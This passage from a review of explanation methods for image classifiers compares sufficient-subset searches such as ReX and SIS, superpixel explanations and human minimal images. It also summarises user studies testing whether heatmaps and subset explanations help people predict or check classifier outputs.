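A ReX set has to keep the label, but the label can lose most of its probability. Kelly and Chockler therefore also look for complete sets, which keep the label when shown alone and change it when hidden. For example, a complete set for a colobus monkey covered the muzzle. Hiding it changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey, so the classifier probably needed this set to tell one kind of monkey from another, but not to recognise a monkey.

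They then added pixels until the complete set also gave the same probability as the whole photograph. Across three networks and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image, but the sets that matched the probability covered about 53%. The second figure was similar when they ranked the pixels with LIME (54%) or Grad-CAM (59%) instead.

A set that covers 4% of a photograph therefore leaves out many pixels that affect the classifier's output. Some of those pixels lower the label's probability. The complete set for the washbasin photograph scored 0.76, compared with 0.60 for the whole image, and the probability came back down only when the set covered 82% of the image. The 53% figure may overstate how many pixels matter, because the probability had to match to four decimal places by default, and a set that narrowly missed would keep growing.

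### Set size and wrong predictions

Carter and colleagues treat a larger sufficient input subset (SIS) as a sign of less overinterpretation, because their volunteers recognised more images when more pixels were visible. By this measure, averaging the outputs of several networks reduces overinterpretation, and so does hiding a random 20% of the pixels in training and testing. Hiding pixels lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it on distorted versions of the images from 75.1% to 80.4%. No volunteers tested whether the larger subsets were easier to recognise. A subset for several networks also has to contain enough evidence for their combined output, so it could be larger without looking any more like the object.

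The two lines of research disagree about whether misclassified images have smaller or larger sets than correctly classified ones. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images at every threshold they tried. They suggest that many errors come from a few misleading pixels. With ReX, Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified images in all 15 networks. They put the average increase at 2.6% of the image, after adjusting for differences between networks, and call the effect small. But the sets themselves are small, so those for misclassified images were about a fifth larger on average, and more than half larger for ConvNeXt-V2 Large.

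The threshold is one possible reason for the conflict. The SIS search includes an image only if the classifier gives its predicted label a probability of at least τ, so with τ = 0.99 the comparison covers only mistakes made with near certainty. ReX has no threshold and also includes images on which two labels are almost tied. Keeping the wrong label ahead of a close rival may take many pixels, which would make the sets for mistakes larger. This can't be the whole explanation if the SIS result also holds at low thresholds, where uncertain images are included too.

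The algorithms also produce sets of very different sizes. For Inception v3, the gradient search needed 9% of the image to reach 90% probability, while ReX needed 24% to meet the weaker requirement of keeping the label first. The two studies used different photographs and possibly different versions of the network, but the size of a set depends on the search as well as on the classifier. If ReX ranks pixels less precisely on misclassified photographs, it will include more unnecessary pixels, and its sets will be larger even if the classifier needs no more of the image.

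The models and data differ too. Carter and colleagues used small networks with ten classes, while Kelly and colleagues used large networks with 1,000 classes, many as similar as "television" and "home theater". Some of the ImageNet "mistakes" may be reasonable answers that don't match the label. The fill value is a less likely cause, because both studies set hidden pixels to zero after preprocessing, which is usually close to the mean colour.

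Running both searches with and without a threshold, on the same network and images, would distinguish between these explanations. Until that is done, an unusually small or large set is not a reliable sign that a prediction is wrong.

### The smallest crops that people recognise

A small reduction in an image can also make a large difference to whether people recognise it. Ullman and colleagues (2016) showed people smaller and smaller crops of photographs. If at least half of the viewers recognised a crop, the researchers tested reduced versions of it, until they found a crop that people recognised but whose reduced versions they did not. Such a crop, called a minimal image, can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. According to *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017), people can consistently point out several parts of the object in a minimal image, which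 makes it very different from the scattered pixels of an SIS.

Recognition dropped by an average of 0.71 for people between a minimal image and its reduced versions, but by only 0.14 for networks. This gap may not reflect a basic difference between human and machine vision, because the crops were chosen where human recognition fails, and a network may fail at others. When Funke and colleagues made the conditions more equal, the difference disappeared. *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021) found a similar gap for short clips of rowing, but those clips were also chosen at the limits of human recognition.

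Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, searched for the crops at which networks fail. They ran three networks on every square crop of a given size from 500 ImageNet photographs, then shifted each crop by one pixel or shrank it by two pixels. For crops with sides a fifth as long as the image's shorter side, at least one of these changes switched ResNet's classification between right and wrong in almost 8% of cases.

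These changes affected people much less than they affected the networks. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 crops and their slightly altered versions to separate groups of 20 people. Human accuracy differed by 14.5 percentage points on average between the two versions, while the networks' confidence differed by 56.

They also compared both kinds of crop on six of Ullman's photographs. People had 5.3 minimal images per photograph and the network had 13.4, and the two sets of locations overlapped by less than 6%. The human ones centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head and wing, while many of the network's contained mostly background.

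Each crop in this study is a connected piece of the photograph, enlarged to fill the network's input. This avoids two problems with pixel subsets, because there is no fill value and no pattern of scattered positions that could act as a code. The difference between people and networks is therefore not just a side effect of masking. But the study used networks from 2014 to 2016, and its results may not carry over to current vision transformers.

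### How superpixels can hide the problem

Five of 50 superpixels show 10% of an image, about as much as the 9% in the average sufficient input subset (SIS) for Inception v3. The superpixels look like pieces of a dog, while the SIS looks like noise. Most of this difference arises because a method that can return only whole superpixels always shows connected patches, whatever the classifier responds to.

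Suppose the dog's ear and muzzle contain 2,000 pixels, and 100 pixels scattered over both are enough for a score of 0.85. A search over superpixels returns the whole ear and muzzle. A reader would naturally conclude that the classifier recognises the shape of an ear, although 95% of these pixels are unnecessary. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point about fixed-grid methods, whose sets are minimal only as combinations of patches and can contain many unneeded pixels.

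Carter and colleagues warn that methods that favour human-looking explanations may mislead people into thinking a model works as intended. Superpixels and the smooth masks of extremal perturbations both build in this preference.

The preference also has a benefit, because a search over superpixels has far fewer chances to find an accidental combination that triggers the label. There are only 142,506 ways to choose five regions out of 30. A classifier can look less sensible than it is on ordinary photographs when the search selects single pixels, and more sensible when it selects superpixels.

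One way to check an explanation is to run backward selection on the pixels inside the chosen regions. If a few scattered pixels are enough to preserve the classifier's score, the regions are sufficient, but their shapes may not matter.

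## Experiments on whether subset explanations help people

People usually recognise superpixels more easily than scattered pixels, but that doesn't mean superpixels help them understand the classifier. To test this, researchers give people a task and compare their results with different explanations, or with and without an explanation. In some tasks, people predict the classifier's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) separates forward simulation, where people predict the output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, where they predict what happens when the input changes. In other tasks, people try to spot the classifier's mistakes.

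No published user study appears to cover LIMA, PhaseWin or TRACE. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other small sets of regions and from wider studies of heatmaps.

### Several sufficient sets in one image

In the photograph of two dogs, either dog is enough for the label, but a reader shown only the left dog may expect the label to disappear when that dog is hidden. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often an image has more than one sufficient set of regions.

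They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 49 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence of VGGNet, a convolutional network. Their beam search used a heatmap to decide which patches to try and extended up to 15 promising sets at once, whereas greedy selection extends only one. For 80% of the photographs, the beam search found such a set with at most ten patches, about a fifth of the image.

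Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.9 sufficient sets per image if the sets share no patches, and 4.5 if they may share one. Their breakdown doesn't fit these averages. With no overlap allowed, it gives only one set for 79% of images, while the table of averages gives two as the most common number. According to the breakdown, at least 18% of images had several sets with no overlap, and at least 31% had several that shared at most one patch. Even by these lower figures, showing a single subset often leaves out an alternative. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* likewise argues that showing only one explanation severely limits insight into the classifier.

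### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues display the alternatives in a structured attention graph. The top row shows three sufficient sets with as little overlap as possible. The rows below show each set with one patch removed, then two, along with the classifier's confidence for each version. VGGNet labelled one photograph of a seashore "shopping cart", and the graph showed that its confidence in that label was 52% from a fence alone and over 83% from the fence and its reflection.

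In the main experiment, 60 engineering students used either the graph or one of two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS. For each of ten photographs, they saw two versions with different parts hidden and were asked which one VGGNet would give the original label more confidently. They answered once without an explanation and once with it.

With the graph, students got 8.6 answers right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports an average accuracy of 57% without an explanation, so the heatmaps did not help. Students with the graph took longer, but they were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident in both.

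The effect is large, but the task favored the graph over the heatmaps. The graph lists the classifier's confidence on masked versions of the same photograph, which the heatmaps do not, and students could click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use some of the classifier's outputs to predict similar ones. It does not show that they could predict its output for a new photograph.

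Another 40 students tested reduced versions of the graph. One group saw only the sufficient sets, the closest condition in these experiments to an ordinary subset explanation. This group's scores were significantly lower than scores with the full graph.

A likely reason is that a sufficient set does not show what happens when one of its regions is missing. In the dog example, the ear and muzzle score 0.85 together but very little separately. In another image, one region of a pair might keep most of the score by itself. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) finds this distinction useful for comparing networks. Reporting the score after removing each region would show readers the difference and take only k more queries.

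Sufficient sets can still be easier to use than a linear surrogate. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) tested rules that state sufficient conditions for a prediction. People predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort when given these rules than when given a linear surrogate.

### Naming the label from the selected parts

A simpler test shows people only the selected features and asks them for the label. Chen and colleagues, who introduced L2X, used it to select ten words from each of 500 film reviews, and online workers judged from those words whether each review was positive or negative. Their judgements matched the classifier's label 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read whole reviews in an earlier study. In a second test, with a different classifier and one selected sentence per review, the judgements matched 77.4% of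 the time.

These figures leave out reviews that the workers judged "neutral", so they overstate how often the words were enough. Chen and colleagues also don't report how well people did with randomly chosen words. Because L2X's selector can reveal the label through which words it chooses, agreement shows that people can interpret the selection but doesn't show that the selection is faithful.

The same kind of test can be run on images, but the result may not hold, because a word such as "boring" keeps its meaning on its own, while a 4 by 4 pixel patch of a handwritten digit means little. Chen and colleagues did not test people on the digits.

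In a pilot study by Schuessler and Weiß (2019), *Minimalistic Explanations*, twenty participants looked at 14 explanations that showed only the decisive image regions, chosen by LIME or by a person. They identified the object 75.6% of the time when the classifier was right and 18.5% when it was wrong. Failing to see the labelled object in the chosen regions may therefore be a useful warning that the classifier is wrong, although 14 explanations are very few.

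*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu et al., 2021) uses a human version of the insertion test, which gradually reveals an image to crowd workers. Such tests measure whether the regions are relevant evidence for people, so a method that ignored the classifier and always showed the main object would do well on them.

### Finding out that a classifier relies on snow

LIME's best-known user study tested whether explanations expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, had snow behind it, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with the superpixels LIME had selected.

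| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no control group. The students saw the same photographs and answered the same questions twice, and the repetition alone may have led some of them to notice the snow. They had also all studied machine learning, and snow is easy to recognise in a superpixel.

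The same paper includes a rare user test of a greedy explanation, though on text rather than images. People saw up to six words from each of several documents and tried to pick the better of two classifiers. They usually picked correctly whether the words came from LIME or from greedy removal, but they did better with LIME.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested extremal perturbations, which select a fixed area of the image instead of a fixed number of regions. They combined masks covering 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image into one heatmap. In the main study, 320 people saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw one kind of explanation.

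A third of the photographs were correctly classified, a third were misclassified, and a third contained small changes designed to fool the classifier. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
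| Heatmap of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three heatmaps were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbations than with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that heatmaps often highlight a large part of the dog without identifying the feature that distinguishes its breed.

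The results looked better when the analysis included only unaltered ImageNet photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Accuracy was then 85% with the classifier's confidence alone and about 87% to 89% with a heatmap. But this range includes the heatmap made without the classifier, so the improvement need not come from learning what the classifier relied on.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, on Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. They hid the class names so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, participants accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones.

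Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. But they did not run the task without explanations, so people might have accepted most predictions anyway.

Their second task reduces this problem by showing heatmaps for four possible classes and asking which class is correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, people chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When the classifier was wrong and people were asked which class it had chosen, they were right 54% of the time. The heatmaps therefore helped people somewhat to identify the classifier's choice, but not to correct it.

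Letting people choose the regions may not help much either. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) let machine learning experts direct a classifier's attention to parts of an image and see its new prediction. They judged 73.6% of predictions correctly, compared to 72.7% with fixed explanations. With only 18 experts, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

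### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021) tested whether explanations teach people rules they can apply to new images. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed responses from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images. They saw explanations only while studying, so an explanation that gave away the label could not help them in the test.

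The table shows usefulness, which is accuracy relative to people who studied without explanations. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
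| Heatmap made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion, which measures the effect of hiding one part of the image at a time, is the closest of these methods to a search over regions. It helped significantly with huskies and wolves but not with the other two tasks. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

The husky result, which came from an experiment with separate control groups, supports Ribeiro and colleagues' finding, although LIME was not among the methods tested. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found less benefit. Heatmaps helped people notice some features the network used but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

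Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what matters there. Snow is obvious once someone looks at the background, but two kinds of fox both have ears, and highlighting an ear doesn't show which aspect of its shape matters. Usefulness was lower when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, although with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could also explain this. The same argument applies to subset explanations. Even if the ear and muzzle are the best pair of regions, selecting them doesn't show whether the classifier uses their shape, colour or texture.

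### Whether better benchmark scores mean more useful explanations

Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with the deletion score. They found at most a weak relationship, and if anything, explanations with better deletion scores were less useful. They did not test the insertion score, which subset searches improve most.

Nguyen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues instead tested measures of location, such as the pointing game. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.22 between these measures and people's accuracy, but they calculated it only for unaltered photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, where people can often recognise the object without help. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between these measures and people's confidence in a prediction. Both results concern overlap with the object, so they provide little evidence about whether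 faithfulness matters to users.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly controlled how correct the explanations were. They used artificial time series instead of images so that people could not rely on recognising an object. Two hundred participants predicted a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted stretches of a curve. Each group saw highlighting that overlapped the stretch that determined the decision by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

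People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and people's accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%. A small improvement in an insertion score, such as the one from starting greedy selection with TRACE, might therefore make no noticeable difference to users, though overlap and insertion scores are not directly comparable.

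Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. People's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), in which 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave "sufficient information" and whether they trusted the classifier. Such ratings measure people's impressions, and "sufficient" here does not mean that the highlighted regions restore the prediction.
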